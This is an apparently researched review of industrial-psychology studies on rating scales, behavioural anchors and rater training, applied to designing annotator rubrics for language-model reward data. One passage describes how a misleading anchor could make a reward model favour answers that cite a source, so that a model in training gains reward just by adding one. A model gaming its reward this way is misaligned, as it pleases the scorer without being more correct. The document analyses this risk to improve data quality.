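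*When Rating Format Induces Different Rating Processes* (Cambon and Steiner, 2015) recounts that Landy and Farr reviewed the field in 1980, found no unequivocal evidence for any one format, and called for a moratorium on format research. Most psychologists complied for the next 30 years. In 2010, Landy noted that the review had drawn on hundreds of articles and that other authors had cited it more than 500 times.

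Several later reviews agreed that format has very little effect, but the National Research Council reports that this holds only when the dimensions and anchors are clearly defined. The literature therefore does not support using undefined numbers like those in the LLM-jp-4 prompt. It suggests that once a scale is properly defined, refining its layout further will help little.

Landy and Farr also reported that using more than five scale points did not make ratings more reliable, and that reliability fell with fewer than three points or more than nine. This finding is about how consistent people's ratings are, so a designer may still have another reason to want finer steps, as Kirk and colleagues did when they used a slider.

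### The objection to the moratorium

Most of the early comparisons judged a format by how much halo and leniency its ratings showed. Hoffman, Gorman and colleagues (2012) argue in *Evidence for the Effectiveness of an Alternative Multisource Performance Rating Methodology* that if those are poor signs of inaccuracy, the comparisons could not show which format was more accurate. They cite research in which these "errors" were weakly related to rating accuracy, and sometimes more halo went with more accuracy. They also point out that rater training has a much better reputation than scale design, and one reason may be that researchers more often tested training against true scores.

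In *It's Okay to Do Rating Format Research Again*, Gorman and Meriac (2015) organised a conference session to argue that a format's design can affect the quality of ratings. In *Time To Change the Bathwater*, Gorman, Cunningham and colleagues (2016) joined a debate about whether employers should abolish ratings. Without taking a side, they asked others in the field to re-examine widespread beliefs about how ratings measure performance.

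The objection is sound, and the contradictory results that Saal and colleagues collected show why. But if low halo is not evidence of accuracy, Campbell's result no longer supports BARS. The early literature contains little evidence about accuracy, so it doesn't establish whether format matters. The next step is to look at studies that did measure accuracy.

### Scales with a built-in standard

Hoffman and colleagues tested a simpler format related to the BARS. Each set of questions appeared below a definition of the dimension, one example of effective behaviour and one of ineffective behaviour. The examples were not attached to particular points on the scale, so they are not strictly anchors. The researchers wanted to put some of the content of rater training on the form itself.

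They first tried it on managers taking an executive MBA, whose supervisors and subordinates filled in the forms. The 131 managers of 2004 and 2005 got the old form and the 190 of the next three years got the new one. A statistical model split the variation in the ratings into parts due to the dimensions, to the type of rater (supervisor or subordinate), and to error:

| | Old form | New form |
|---|---|---|
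| Variation due to dimensions | 19% | 31% |
| Variation due to type of rater | 32% | 30% |
| Error | 50% | 40% |
| Average correlation between dimensions | 0.58 | 0.40 |

Raters with the new form seem to have distinguished more clearly between the dimensions. But the two groups of managers came from different years and were not randomly assigned to a form, and the team had also revised other parts of the questionnaire. The new form also added definitions that the old one lacked, so any improvement might be due entirely to the definitions rather than the examples. The study also had no true scores to compare the ratings with.

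A laboratory study dealt with most of these problems. It randomly assigned 151 undergraduates to three groups. All of them watched two videotaped meetings between a manager and a subordinate and rated the manager, who did well in one meeting and badly in the other, on five dimensions. Three experienced assessors had agreed on the true scores. One group used the new form, and the control group used the same form with the definitions but without the examples. The third group used the control form after 45 minutes of frame-of-reference training, which teaches raters a shared standard through scored examples, practice and feedback. This group did about as well overall as the group with the new form.

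The researchers used Cronbach's four measures of error and a fifth measure, based on correlations with the true scores:

| Measure | Form with examples | Control form | Clear difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elevation (lower is better) | 0.63 | 0.71 | Yes |
| Differential elevation (lower is better) | 0.31 | 0.36 | No |
| Stereotype accuracy (lower is better) | 0.28 | 0.31 | No |
| Differential accuracy (lower is better) | 0.20 | 0.24 | Yes |
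| Correlation measure (higher is better) | 1.03 | 0.62 | Yes |

The gain is largest on the correlation measure, at about 0.8 standard deviations. The gains in elevation and differential accuracy are between 0.3 and 0.4. Hoffman and colleagues call the effects generally small to moderate.

When one rater scores both answers, elevation error cancels, so a developer who trains on such comparisons gains nothing from reducing it. Differential elevation, the error in judging which item is better overall, does not cancel, but here the examples made no clear difference to it, even though one manager was plainly better than the other. The examples did improve differential accuracy, and that improvement would carry into comparisons. Raters with examples on the form were better at seeing what each manager was good and bad at. That would help a developer who collects separate scores for correctness and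 clarity more than one who collects a single overall verdict.

### Letting the computer choose the descriptions

Borman, Buck and colleagues (2001), in *An Examination of the Comparative Reliability, Validity, and Accuracy of Performance Ratings*, used a computer-adaptive method that hides the scale from the rater. The method uses a stock of statements about behaviour, each with a known level of effectiveness. The computer shows two statements, and the rater picks the one that describes the worker better. The computer then updates its estimate of the worker's level, uses that estimate to choose another pair, and repeats the process until it has a score. If a rater keeps picking the more effective statement, the estimate rises and later pairs can describe more effective behaviour.

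The team filmed six office workers performing at scripted levels on three dimensions, and 112 people rated them. Each rater used the adaptive method and one of two conventional formats. The standard error of measurement, the typical size of the random error in a score, was 23% to 37% lower with the adaptive method than with the conventional formats. To get the same reduction from a conventional format, an employer would have to average roughly 1.7 to 2.5 independent ratings of each worker.

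The method made scores much steadier but brought them only slightly closer to the true scores. Validity rose by 0.18 standard deviations, and the median improvement in accuracy across Cronbach's measures was 0.08. Both results were statistically significant, but an effect of 0.08 is tiny. Steadier scores are still useful in reward data, because noise shrinks the differences that a reward model learns, although a developer could also get them by paying for more ratings.

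Borman's raters compared descriptions of one worker, whereas annotators usually compare two answers with each other. In 1997 Wagner and Goffin tested something closer to what annotators do, and found that rating people relative to others was more accurate than rating them in absolute terms. People in a later study by Roch and colleagues thought absolute ratings were fairer, so employees may resent relative ones, but this concern doesn't apply to rating model answers.

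### Wording that helps to rank, and wording that helps to describe

Cambon and Steiner varied the kind of statement raters judged, whereas the studies above varied how much guidance raters got. In two experiments, participants watched videotapes of seven people talking about their own work, as if in an appraisal interview, and rated them with one of three types of item. The item for honesty, for example, could be the trait itself, a description of what the person does ("someone who always admits his own mistakes"), or a description of how others treat the person ("someone people go to for an objective opinion").

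Items about how others treat the person led participants to distinguish more between the seven people, and they also reduced differential elevation error. Items about what the person does led participants to distinguish more between the qualities of each person. (Distinguishing more is not the same as being right, and only the first finding comes with a clear gain in accuracy.)

This fits Hoffman's laboratory study, where examples of behaviour improved the rating of each manager's strengths and weaknesses but did not clearly improve the overall ranking. If the pattern holds for text, "the code has no syntax errors" would be a good item for diagnosing what is wrong with an answer, and "a user could paste this in and carry on working" would be better for choosing between two answers. This is a guess from research on people in interviews, but it suggests that a developer should decide whether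 the scores are for diagnosis or ranking before deciding how concrete to make the anchors.

### Results in favour of fewer anchors

In Parrill's *Revisiting Rating Format Research* (1999), a Virginia Tech thesis, 90 people read descriptions of hypothetical teachers and rated the teachers on a computer. They used a behaviorally anchored rating scale (BARS), a graphic scale with numbers, or a graphic scale with no anchors. The scale with no anchors did best on some measures of accuracy. Its users also agreed with one another more, liked it more and felt more comfortable with it.

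This evidence comes from one thesis, set against a journal literature, and the advantage did not extend to every kind of accuracy. But its raters read text and scored it on a screen, which makes the task more like annotation than any of the videotape studies. The format that did better was also close to the slider in the PRISM study, which likewise hid the numbers. Raters may have already learned what they needed from the short written descriptions, so the BARS anchors gave them a second description to reconcile with the first. Hoffman and colleagues cite similar complaints from earlier work, that BARS anchors can be so specific that raters struggle to match them to what they saw, or that two different anchors can both fit the same person.

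Byerly tested whether a five-point BARS needs an anchor at every point or at only three. Participants watched six university lecturers on video and rated them with one version or the other. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the two. An earlier thesis by Iseral on rating job interviews found that five anchors helped, but only on a measure of over-rating and under-rating.

Byerly's study could easily have missed a real difference. About 204 people started it and only 77 passed the attention checks, which required 12 correct answers out of 36 to questions such as what subject the lecturer was teaching. That left 41 people with five anchors and 36 with three. With groups of this size, an ordinary comparison of averages has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the difference is at least 0.64 standard deviations. To detect an effect of 0.18, the size of Borman's gain in validity,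 it would need nearly 500 people in each group. So the result rules out a dramatic benefit from the extra anchors and not much else. (It also says something about recruiting raters online, since many of the people who started were evidently not watching the lectures.)

BARS have kept a better reputation in hiring. Kell, Martin-Raugh and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring Methods for Developing Behaviorally Anchored Rating Scales*, call them an essential part of structured interviews and associate them with better prediction, higher reliability and less bias. A structured interview puts the same questions to every candidate, which resembles collecting several answers to one prompt. The association may partly reflect the employers, since those who put in the effort to build BARS may also run better interviews in other ways. The effect of a format may also depend on how raters are trained, so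 Pulakos (1984), in *The Interactive Effects of Format and Training on Performance Appraisal Accuracy*, studied the two together.

### Anchors that pull scores towards them

In the studies described so far, anchors at worst failed to improve ratings. *Behavioral Anchors as a Source of Bias in Rating* (Murphy and Constans, 1987) showed that anchors can also make ratings worse. The experiment used a weakness of concrete examples. Even a lecturer who is good overall has some bad moments, and an anchor may happen to describe one of them.

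In one experiment, 180 people watched videotaped lectures and rated them. Every scale included examples of behavior that appeared on the tapes but was not typical of the lecturer's performance. The examples described good performance on some scales and bad performance on others. Half of the participants read the scales before watching, and the other half saw them only afterwards.

The ratings moved towards the unrepresentative anchors. A lecturer got higher scores for the same lecture on a scale that described a good moment than on one that described a bad moment. Reading the scale beforehand did not significantly change the size of this bias.

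The experiment varied when people saw the scale to help locate the cause. If the anchors had worked by directing attention during the lecture, they should have had more effect on people who read them beforehand, since those who first saw the scale after the tape could not have watched any differently because of it. Murphy and Constans concluded that the anchors probably did not distort what people observed and stored in memory, but may have distorted what they recalled. On this account, reading about a moment brings it to mind, and raters then give it too much weight.

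The evidence against an effect on observation is weaker than the evidence for the bias. If the participants were evenly divided among the four combinations of scale and order, the experiment measured the difference in bias between the two orders only half as precisely as the overall bias. It had an 80% chance of detecting an overall bias of about 0.4 standard deviations, but to have the same chance of being detected, the effect of reading the scale first would have had to increase the bias by more than 0.8 standard deviations. The experiment could therefore have missed a modest effect on what people watched for.

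### Does the bias spread?

A follow-up, *Bias in Behaviorally Anchored Rating Scales* (1989), tested whether misleading anchors on one scale affect ratings on other dimensions. In two studies, the researchers altered the anchors on one of the 1987 scales and examined ratings on others, some close in meaning to the altered scale and some less so. Neither study found any effect on the other scales. The paper concludes that this kind of bias will not substantially affect ratings in organisations.

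That is reasonable for an appraisal form with many dimensions. If a misleading anchor adds one point to one dimension out of ten, the average rises by 0.1. The effect can be larger in reward data. In the HelpSteer2 formula, correctness has a weight of 0.8, so one extra point for correctness raises the reward by 0.8. On a form with a single scale for overall quality, no other dimensions dilute the error. The conclusion about organisations also assumes that most of the scales are sound, but a hurried designer might write every anchor carelessly.

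Piotrowski, Barnes-Farrell and Esrig published a second follow-up in the same year, *Behaviorally Anchored Bias* (1989), which repeated and extended the original experiment. Cambon and Steiner cite it among studies suggesting that formats can influence both what raters observe and what they recall. But they also cite Murphy and Constans for both effects, even though Murphy and Constans thought an effect on observation unlikely, so the citation is a poor basis for deciding between the two explanations.

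### Can it happen with the text in view?

If the bias depends on faulty memory, annotators should be largely safe from it, because they can scroll up and check whether the one good paragraph was typical of the answer. But an annotator who reads a long answer once and then fills in the form is working from memory, even though the text is still on the screen, and people who are paid for quick work have little reason to read it twice. The protection should therefore be strongest for short answers and weakest for long ones, especially when annotators compare two long answers.

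Another possible explanation of the 1987 result, which does not involve memory, is that raters treat the anchor as a rule. If a form puts "answers a student's question clearly" beside the 6, raters may read this as an instruction to give a 6 to anyone who did that, when the designer meant it as one of many examples of work at that level. Hoffman and colleagues cite a 1989 paper by Hauenstein and Foti which found that raters do confuse examples with rules. Following a rule would produce the results Murphy and Constans obtained, because raters can apply it equally well whether they receive the form before or after the lecture.

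The lack of spread to other scales fits rule-following slightly better than biased recall. If an anchor had reminded raters of a bad moment and lowered their opinion of the lecturer, their ratings on similar dimensions should have dropped somewhat too. Raters who were only doing what one scale appeared to require would have rated the other scales as usual. This inference rests on a null result, so it is weak evidence, but it favours the explanation that is worse for reward data. Annotators can follow such a rule more easily when they have the text in view, because they can search for the feature named in the anchor and find it.

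Suppose a correctness scale has "gives a source for a factual claim" beside the 5. Answer A cites one source and makes several false claims, and deserves a 2. Answer B cites nothing and has only a minor slip, and deserves a 4. An annotator who gives equal weight to the anchor and to the actual quality will score A at:

½ × 2 + ½ × 5 = 3.5

B matches none of the anchors on the scale, so its rating stays at 4. The gap has shrunk from 2 points to half a point, and if the anchor's weight rises above two thirds, A gets the higher rating. The error does not cancel because only one of the answers contains the feature. Over many such pairs, a reward model would learn to give higher rewards to answers that include a source, and the language model in training could then increase its reward by adding one.

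An experiment could test whether the bias comes from memory or from the wording of the anchors. Annotators would score the same answers using either representative or unrepresentative anchors, and half of them would keep the text on the screen while scoring. If the bias disappears when the text is visible, memory was responsible. If it remains, the wording of the anchors is the cause.

It matters whether an anchor describes one moment or the whole answer. One good sentence is enough to satisfy "gives a source for a factual claim", but the HelpSteer2 wording for a correctness score of 3 requires that a response contain nothing misleading or made up, so the annotator has to check all of it. The honesty anchors in the Apertus rubric also refer to the whole answer. Rubrics worded this way are less exposed to the bias than a traditional BARS, which starts from a collection of single incidents.

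## Experiments on rater training

Without training, raters have to work out what the anchors on a form mean. A trainer can explain the anchors, show what a 3 looks like, and correct raters who treat an example as a rule. In Hoffman's laboratory study, this kind of training worked about as well as putting examples on the form. Many earlier trainers instead taught raters to avoid sets of scores that looked wrong.

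### Four kinds of training

Woehr and Huffcutt (1994), in *Rater training for performance appraisal*, sorted training programmes into rater error, performance dimension, behavioural observation and frame-of-reference training.

Rater error training tells people to avoid halo, leniency and similar errors. It can be a brief lecture, such as the one Borman gave 90 managers in 1975, which advised them not to cluster their scores across dimensions. Latham, Wexley and Pursell developed a longer workshop (*Training Managers to Minimize Rating Errors in the Observation of Behavior*, 1975), and Pulakos borrowed its main steps (*A Comparison of Two Rater Training Programs*, 1983). Trainees watch someone at work on videotape and rate them. The trainer puts everyone's scores on a flipchart, and the group discusses why they differ. The trainer then points out signs of halo, leniency or central tendency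 in the pattern of scores, without addressing whether the scores are right, and the group discusses how to avoid these errors.

Performance dimension training teaches raters what each dimension means, and sometimes involves them in designing or revising the scale they will use. Few researchers have tested it on its own. Rosales Sánchez, Díaz-Cabrera and Hernández-Fernaud (2019), in *Does effectiveness in performance appraisal improve with rater training?*, found no study of its effect on accuracy when used alone. However, one thesis, *An examination of the effects of rater training and individual prototypes*, tested this and found that trained raters were more accurate.

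Behavioural observation training teaches people to notice and remember what happened. In the version that Pulakos scripted for a 1984 dissertation, trainees memorise a list of important behaviours, write it out from memory, correct their mistakes and do it again. While watching a tape of a manager, they ask themselves whether each action is on the list and, if so, how many times it has happened so far. The trainer tells them not to think about whether the behaviour is good or bad. Other versions teach people to take notes or keep a diary.

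Frame-of-reference training teaches a shared standard. The same dissertation contains a full script, which runs as follows:

1. The trainer explains that a job has several dimensions and that a rater should judge the person on each of them.
2. The trainer hands out the rating scales and a list that defines the dimensions.
3. For each dimension, the trainer describes good and bad performance in general terms. A manager who structures an interview well, for example, states its purpose and stays in control of it.
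4. The trainer goes through the scale with specific examples, contrasting a behaviour that deserves a 6 with one that deserves a 5 and another that deserves a 3.
5. Trainees watch a five-minute tape without taking notes. They look for behaviour that belongs to each dimension and try to match it to a level as they watch.
6. They rate the manager. Taking one dimension at a time, the trainer writes each trainee's score on a flipchart, the group uses the anchors to discuss any differences, and the trainer reveals the correct score.
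7. They repeat the exercise with a second tape.

The session lasts about an hour and a half. The correct scores are the averages from 14 expert raters, who had studied the scripts of the tapes beforehand and agreed closely with one another. The experiment then tests trainees against the same panel's scores, so "accuracy" means how well people apply the standard they have just learned. This is the kind of accuracy that matters to a developer who has already decided what a good answer is, though a manager might object that the panel's standard is wrong.

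### Fewer errors, less accuracy

Bernardin and Pence showed in 1980 that error training can make ratings less accurate. According to Raczynski (2014), in *Comparing the Effectiveness of Self-Paced and Collaborative Frame-of-Reference Training on Rater Accuracy*, Bernardin and Pence randomly divided 72 students into three groups. One group learned to recognise leniency and halo in sets of ratings, another learned about the dimensions, with examples of low, middling and high performance, and the third had no training. The students then rated two instructors on 13 dimensions, and an independent group of raters supplied the reference scores. The error-trained students showed less leniency and halo, but their ratings were less accurate than those of both other groups.

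The tapes that Pulakos used can show how this happens. One of the eight managers on them was poor at everything, and the experts' average scores were between 1.5 and 2.8, out of 7, on all five dimensions that the students rated. Suppose that one rater sees that the manager is poor and gives a 2 on every dimension. Another rater, who has just heard a lecture on halo, assumes that the manager must be better at some things than at others and spreads the scores out.

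| Dimension | Experts | Even rater | Spreading rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structuring the interview | 2.79 | 2 | 1 |
| Rapport | 1.50 | 2 | 3 |
| Resolving conflict | 2.07 | 2 | 2 |
| Developing the subordinate | 2.71 | 2 | 4 |
| Motivating the subordinate | 2.29 | 2 | 2 |
| Average distance from the experts | | 0.47 | 0.99 |

If halo is measured by the spread of the scores, the rater who gives even scores shows as much halo as possible, and the rater who spreads them out shows much less. But the second rater's scores are twice as far from the experts' scores. The lecture described what a good set of scores looks like but didn't help raters judge the manager. Pulakos cites a suggestion by Landy and Farr, and by Wherry, that error training merely replaces one habit of responding with another. Warnings about leniency can also make scores less accurate, because a supervisor who has learned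 to distrust high scores will mark down a team that deserves them.

In reward data, this habit could change which answer wins. Suppose one answer deserves 5 on each of three dimensions and another deserves 5, 5 and 4. An annotator who distrusts identical scores may give the first answer 5, 5 and 3, so it loses with a total of 13 to 14. The error doesn't cancel out, because it affects only answers that are equally good on every dimension.

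Pulakos compared the two approaches directly by randomly assigning 108 students to error training, accuracy training (her name at the time for a frame-of-reference programme), both, or neither. Accuracy training made ratings more accurate and less lenient. Error training reduced halo but had no effect on accuracy, and students who had both kinds were less accurate than those who had accuracy training alone. Every session lasted about 90 minutes, so the combined group had less time for accuracy training, which could explain its lower accuracy even if error training does no harm.

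Other studies also found that reducing errors is not enough. In *Format and Training Effects on Rating Accuracy and Rater Errors*, Borman (1979) found that training reduced halo more for one job than for the other, but did not improve accuracy. In Rosales Sánchez et al. (2019), error training raised students' average score on a test about rating biases from 2.7 to 7.7 out of 10. They still scored 7.4 a month later, but their ratings came no closer to those of the experts.

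### What the meta-analyses found

Woehr and Huffcutt combined the results of 29 studies. They looked at the effect of training on halo, leniency, rating accuracy and observational accuracy, which is how well raters can report what they saw. Roch, Woehr and colleagues (2012), in *Rater training revisited*, updated the results for frame-of-reference training and report using more than four times as many studies as the earlier review. Rosales Sánchez and colleagues give these effects from the two reviews, in standard deviations:

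| Training | Outcome | Review | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frame-of-reference | Rating accuracy | 1994 | 0.83 |
| Frame-of-reference | Rating accuracy | 2012 | 0.50 |
| Behavioural observation | Rating accuracy | 1994 | 0.77 |
| Behavioural observation | Observational accuracy | 1994 | 0.49 |

If accuracy follows a normal curve, an effect of 0.83 means the average trained rater is more accurate than about 80% of untrained raters, and an effect of 0.50 means more accurate than about 69%. The lower figure deserves more weight because it comes from more studies. It is still a useful gain, and larger than most gains from changing the rating form.

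These averages depend on how reviewers classify training programmes, and the right category is not always obvious. Raczynski classifies the 1975 workshop by Latham and colleagues as frame-of-reference training, although its stated purpose was to eliminate rating errors. Pulakos compared error training with accuracy training, which Raczynski classifies as frame-of-reference training but the 2019 paper classifies as performance dimension training.

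Researchers also measure accuracy in several ways. Some use Cronbach's four components. Others use distance, the average gap between a rater's scores and the true scores with the sign ignored:

distance = average of |s − t|

Borman's differential accuracy, which shares a name with one of Cronbach's components but works differently, is a correlation. For one dimension, the researcher correlates a rater's scores for several people with those people's true scores. The researcher then transforms each correlation r, so that the results are easier to average and compare:

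z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r))

Two raters can be equally accurate when measured by distance but not when measured by correlation. Suppose three managers deserve 2, 4 and 6. One rater gives them 3, 5 and 7, and another gives them 2, 6 and 5. Both raters have an average distance of 1 from the deserved ratings. The first rater's correlation with those ratings is perfect, but the second's is only 0.72, and the second rater puts the last two managers in the wrong order.

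Roch and colleagues found that frame-of-reference training produced the largest gains in Borman's differential accuracy and in behavioural accuracy, which concerns the behaviour that raters observed. Borman's measure is a correlation, so, like a comparison, it is unaffected by a rater's constant leniency or severity. This is good news for developers who train on comparisons, because rater training seems to help most with an aspect of accuracy that affects which answer wins.

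### Matching the training to the scale

Raters use a BARS to judge how good someone's performance was, and a behavioural observation scale to rate how often specific behaviours occurred. Pulakos (1984), in *The Development of Training Programs to Increase Accuracy with Different Rating Formats*, suspected that the two scales require different skills and therefore different training.

She randomly assigned 144 students to six groups of 24. Half of the groups rated managers on a BARS, and the other half counted behaviours from 0 to "3+". With each scale, one group had frame-of-reference training, one had observation training, and one spent the same time on a role-play exercise that had nothing to do with rating. They then watched six tapes, and the results were:

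| Training | Distance, BARS | Distance, behaviour counts | Agreement, BARS | Agreement, behaviour counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frame-of-reference | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| Observation | 1.17 | 0.20 | 0.62 | 0.76 |
| Role play | 1.36 | 0.41 | 0.50 | 0.62 |

A lower distance means more accurate ratings. Distances can't be compared between the two scales, because one scale has seven points and the other has only a few possible counts. On each scale, ratings were most accurate after the training designed for it. Agreement between raters followed the same pattern, but the groups were so small that only one of the differences in agreement was statistically significant.

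In the mismatched groups, observation training helped students who used the BARS somewhat, probably because they remembered what the manager had done and could match it to anchors that described similar behaviour. Frame-of-reference training did not help students with counting. Pulakos's explanation is that these students watched for how good the manager was, formed a general judgement, and could not turn it into a count afterwards.

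On the BARS, frame-of-reference training outperformed the role play by about two standard deviations, several times the average effect in the meta-analyses. The trainees had practised on two tapes from the same set as the test tapes, with the same actor playing the same subordinate, so the test was close to what they had rehearsed. A developer should expect smaller gains when annotators train on a few prompts and then rate answers to thousands of different ones.

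The distinction between judging and counting also applies to model answers. An annotator who scores overall helpfulness has to know how helpful an answer must be to get a 3, while one who counts false claims has to practise finding them. If the parallel holds, training on answers scored for helpfulness would do little to help annotators count false claims.

### Practice or content?

Frame-of-reference training combines explanations, scored examples, practice and feedback, and experiments have often compared the full training with very little training. *Rater training: Understanding effects of training content, practice ratings, and feedback* used a more rigorous control group to test which parts are effective. Making repeated practice ratings improved accuracy, and feedback on those ratings improved it further. The content meant to teach accuracy made raters agree more with one another but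 did not make them more accurate than the control group.

This challenges the usual explanation for why the training works. It also shows the risk of checking only whether raters agree, since by that measure the content would have looked like a success. A Virginia Tech thesis, *Differentiating Rater Accuracy Training Programs* (2000), also casts doubt on the usual explanation. One group in the study received numerical feedback on accuracy without a training lecture, and the feedback alone was enough to improve some types of accuracy.

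Practice seems to improve accuracy much less when raters aren't shown the right answers. In Pulakos's 1983 experiment, the error-trained students practised with the same scales and two tapes as the accuracy-trained students, but became no more accurate. The warnings about errors may have cancelled out some benefit from the practice. The untrained students in the 2019 study rated the same fictitious employee three times over about a month without feedback. Their ratings differed from the experts' by an average of 0.9 points the first time and 0.8 the other two times.

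The 1984 experiment is harder to reconcile with the view that the content of training adds nothing. Among students who used the same scale, both trained groups practised on the same two tapes and received the same kind of feedback, but what the trainer had taught them beforehand made a large difference to their accuracy. The frame-of-reference trainees who had to count behaviours also got practice and feedback, yet they did no better than the students who had spent the time on a role play.

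One possible explanation is that content helps when it supplies something that the form and the feedback do not. The students with observation training had memorised the behaviours covered by their form, which is more useful than a general account of the dimensions. They also had only two practice tapes. With so few, a trainee may need an explanation to learn from each correct score, whereas someone given dozens of correct scores could work out the standard without a lecture. No experiment described here varied both the amount of practice and the content in a way that would settle this.

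### Working adults and the passage of time

Many of these raters were students who watched short tapes straight after training. Pulakos's tapes lasted five to nine minutes, and she warned that nobody could remember so much detail over the six months or year an appraisal covers. She thought the results would apply best to short tasks such as job interviews, and rating a model's answer is also a short task. A more serious question is whether the effects of training last, since annotators may work on a project for weeks.

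There is some evidence that the effects of rater training last. Roch and O'Sullivan (2003), in *Frame of reference rater training issues*, found that frame-of-reference training could still improve accuracy when people rated two weeks later. Latham and colleagues randomly assigned 60 managers to their workshop, a group discussion or no training, and tested them six months later. As Raczynski describes the test, each manager watched one of two versions of interviews with four job candidates. One candidate, for example, began well and then faded in one version, but began less well and improved in the other. Managers from the workshop gave each candidate much the same average rating in both versions, while the untrained managers' ratings differed between versions for three of the four.

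This is better evidence for error training than a drop in halo scores, because the researchers changed something that should not have affected the rating and checked whether it did. But it doesn't show that the ratings were right. As Raczynski points out, there were no expert scores, and managers who gave both versions the same wrong rating would have passed.

Rosales Sánchez and colleagues tested both students and working adults. The 85 students and 42 employees watched a half-hour video of an office worker over five working days, and rated the worker before training, after it and again a month later. (Most of the employees held positions in which they supervised or had to assess others.) Three experts agreed on reference scores. The employee study compared an untrained group with two programmes, one that combined dimension and frame-of-reference training, and a longer one that added error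 and observation training. These are the average distances from the experts on a nine-point scale for how well the worker carried out the tasks of the job:

| Group | Before | After | A month later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students, frame-of-reference and dimensions | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Students, all four kinds | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Students, no training | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Employees, frame-of-reference and dimensions | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
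| Employees, all four kinds | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Employees, no training | 1.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Among the students, both of these programmes brought ratings closer to the experts' ratings, and adding the other kinds of training made no visible difference. Among the employees, only the group with all four kinds was clearly more accurate than the untrained group. That group also rated the worker's helpfulness beyond the formal job more accurately than the other two groups did. Error training did no apparent harm here, perhaps because the longer programme did not have to fit everything into 90 minutes.

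These results are encouraging but not strong. The employees joined groups based on their availability, so the groups may have already differed, and each had only 13 to 15 people. The measure compares a rater's overall score for one worker with the experts' overall score of 4.9, so it mainly detects whether the rater was too generous or too strict. The students with frame-of-reference training, for instance, went from an average of 5.5 to 5.1. That kind of error cancels when one annotator scores both answers, and the study can't show whether training helps people tell a better worker from a worse one.

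Tests with professionals have had mixed results. *Examiner training and calibration for simulated clinical examinations*, a review of research in medical and related education, describes an experiment in which 21 physicians scored videos of 242 medical students examining patients. Some of the physicians had attended a 90-minute workshop four days earlier, where they scored four recordings and discussed them. The workshop had no measurable effect on accuracy and made the physicians stricter. The review mentions no feedback on correct scores. If they received none, the result would fit the other evidence that practice alone is not enough.

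Wirz, Melchers and colleagues had a more favourable result. They used ratings of presentations from a simulated selection procedure to work out how the accuracy of assessor teams would vary with their size, training and professional background. Training had the largest effect. A developer with a fixed budget must similarly choose between training annotators and paying for more of them, and this result favours training.

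Raczynski's own experiment is the closest to annotation, because the raters read and scored text. Raczynski randomly assigned 66 raters on a state writing assessment to two forms of frame-of-reference training. Some worked through scored essays as a group with a trainer, and others did so at their own pace and met the trainer individually. All of them then scored 50 essays for ideas, organisation, style and conventions, and Raczynski compared their scores with those of experts. The two methods worked equally well, which suggests that annotators could train separately, without the cost of bringing them together to discuss their scores. The experiment had no untrained group, so it doesn't show how much either method helped.

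## Field studies of ratings in organisations

Supervisors may have reasons to give generous scores that raters in an experiment usually lack, because an appraisal may decide the pay of someone they have to keep working with. Researchers can't script an employee's year as they can a videotape for an experiment, so most field studies compare raters with one another or compare ratings given for different purposes.

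### How much of a rating comes from the rater

Many employers collect ratings of a manager from bosses, peers (colleagues of the same rank), subordinates and the manager. With at least two bosses, two peers and two subordinates, a researcher can divide the variation in the scores into five parts:

- general performance, which is whatever all the raters agree on across every dimension
- performance on one dimension, which is whatever they all agree on about that dimension alone
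- the rater's position, which covers what two bosses, for example, have in common beyond what they share with everyone else
- the individual rater, which covers anything that runs through all of one person's scores for the manager and through nobody else's
- random error, which is the rest

Mount and colleagues (1998) analysed ratings of 2,350 managers, with seven raters for each. The individual rater accounted for 72% of the variation, according to *Rater Source Effects Are Alive and Well After All* (Hoffman, Lance and colleagues, 2010). *Understanding the latent structure of job performance ratings* (Scullen, Mount and Goff, 2000) put the individual rater's share at 62% in one sample and 53% in another. The managers' performance, general and by dimension combined, accounted for only 21% and 25%.

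Even without a statistical model, the correlations behind such estimates show how much scores depend on the rater. Hoffman's team had ratings of another 22,420 managers. When two people rated the same manager on the same dimension, their scores correlated at only 0.21 on average. When one person rated a manager on two different dimensions, the scores correlated at 0.81. A boss's score for a manager's technical skill was therefore a much better guide to that boss's score for the manager's leadership than to another rater's score for technical skill.

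Pay was probably not the reason, because the ratings in Scullen's samples and in Hoffman's larger one were for the managers' own development. Raters had less cause to inflate them than ratings that decide a raise.

In Hoffman's larger sample, 156,940 respondents rated 22,420 managers, with seven different people rating each manager. Because each respondent rated only one manager, the data can't separate a boss who is strict with everyone from a boss who has a low opinion of this manager in particular. The 72% attributed to individual raters includes both effects. When one annotator scores two answers, only general strictness cancels out, so the 72% is not the share of error in a comparison between them. To estimate that share, a developer would need data that separate the two effects.

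### Whether disagreement is error

Mount and colleagues concluded that a rater's position hardly matters, and that two bosses agree no more than a boss and a peer. They compared a statistical model in which each rater had a separate impression of the manager with one in which raters in the same position had identical impressions. The second model fitted badly, but this doesn't rule out that two bosses could share part of an impression.

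Hoffman and colleagues allowed for partial sharing and reanalysed Mount's data along with their own. Their model fitted about as well as Mount's separate impressions did, and was simpler. These are the average shares in their two samples and in Scullen's two:

| Source of variation | Scullen and colleagues | Hoffman and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Performance of the person rated | 23% | 10.5% |
| Individual rater | 58% | 55% |
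| Rater's position | 8% | 22% |
| Random error | 14.5% | 14.5% |

(The columns add up to slightly more than 100%, probably because the figures for position leave out self-ratings.)

Under the new model, the individual rater accounted for 49% in Mount's data and position for 25%. The total, 74%, is close to Mount's 72%, so the two analyses agree about how much of a rating depends on the rater. They differ only over how much of that is shared by raters in the same position. The difference between Hoffman's and Scullen's results is harder to resolve. Hoffman's team argue that Scullen's method attributes too much to performance when raters in different positions have similar impressions, as they did here.

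Hoffman and colleagues take the shared part as a sign that people in different positions see different sides of a manager. After correction for random error, the views of bosses and peers correlated at 0.86, those of peers and subordinates at 0.69, and those of bosses and subordinates at 0.55. The further apart two groups were in the hierarchy, the less they agreed. The groups may see different behaviour, mean different things by "leadership", or want different things from the manager. *Rater source factors represent important subcomponents of the criterion construct space* also treats these differences as alternative, perhaps equally valid views rather than mere halo.

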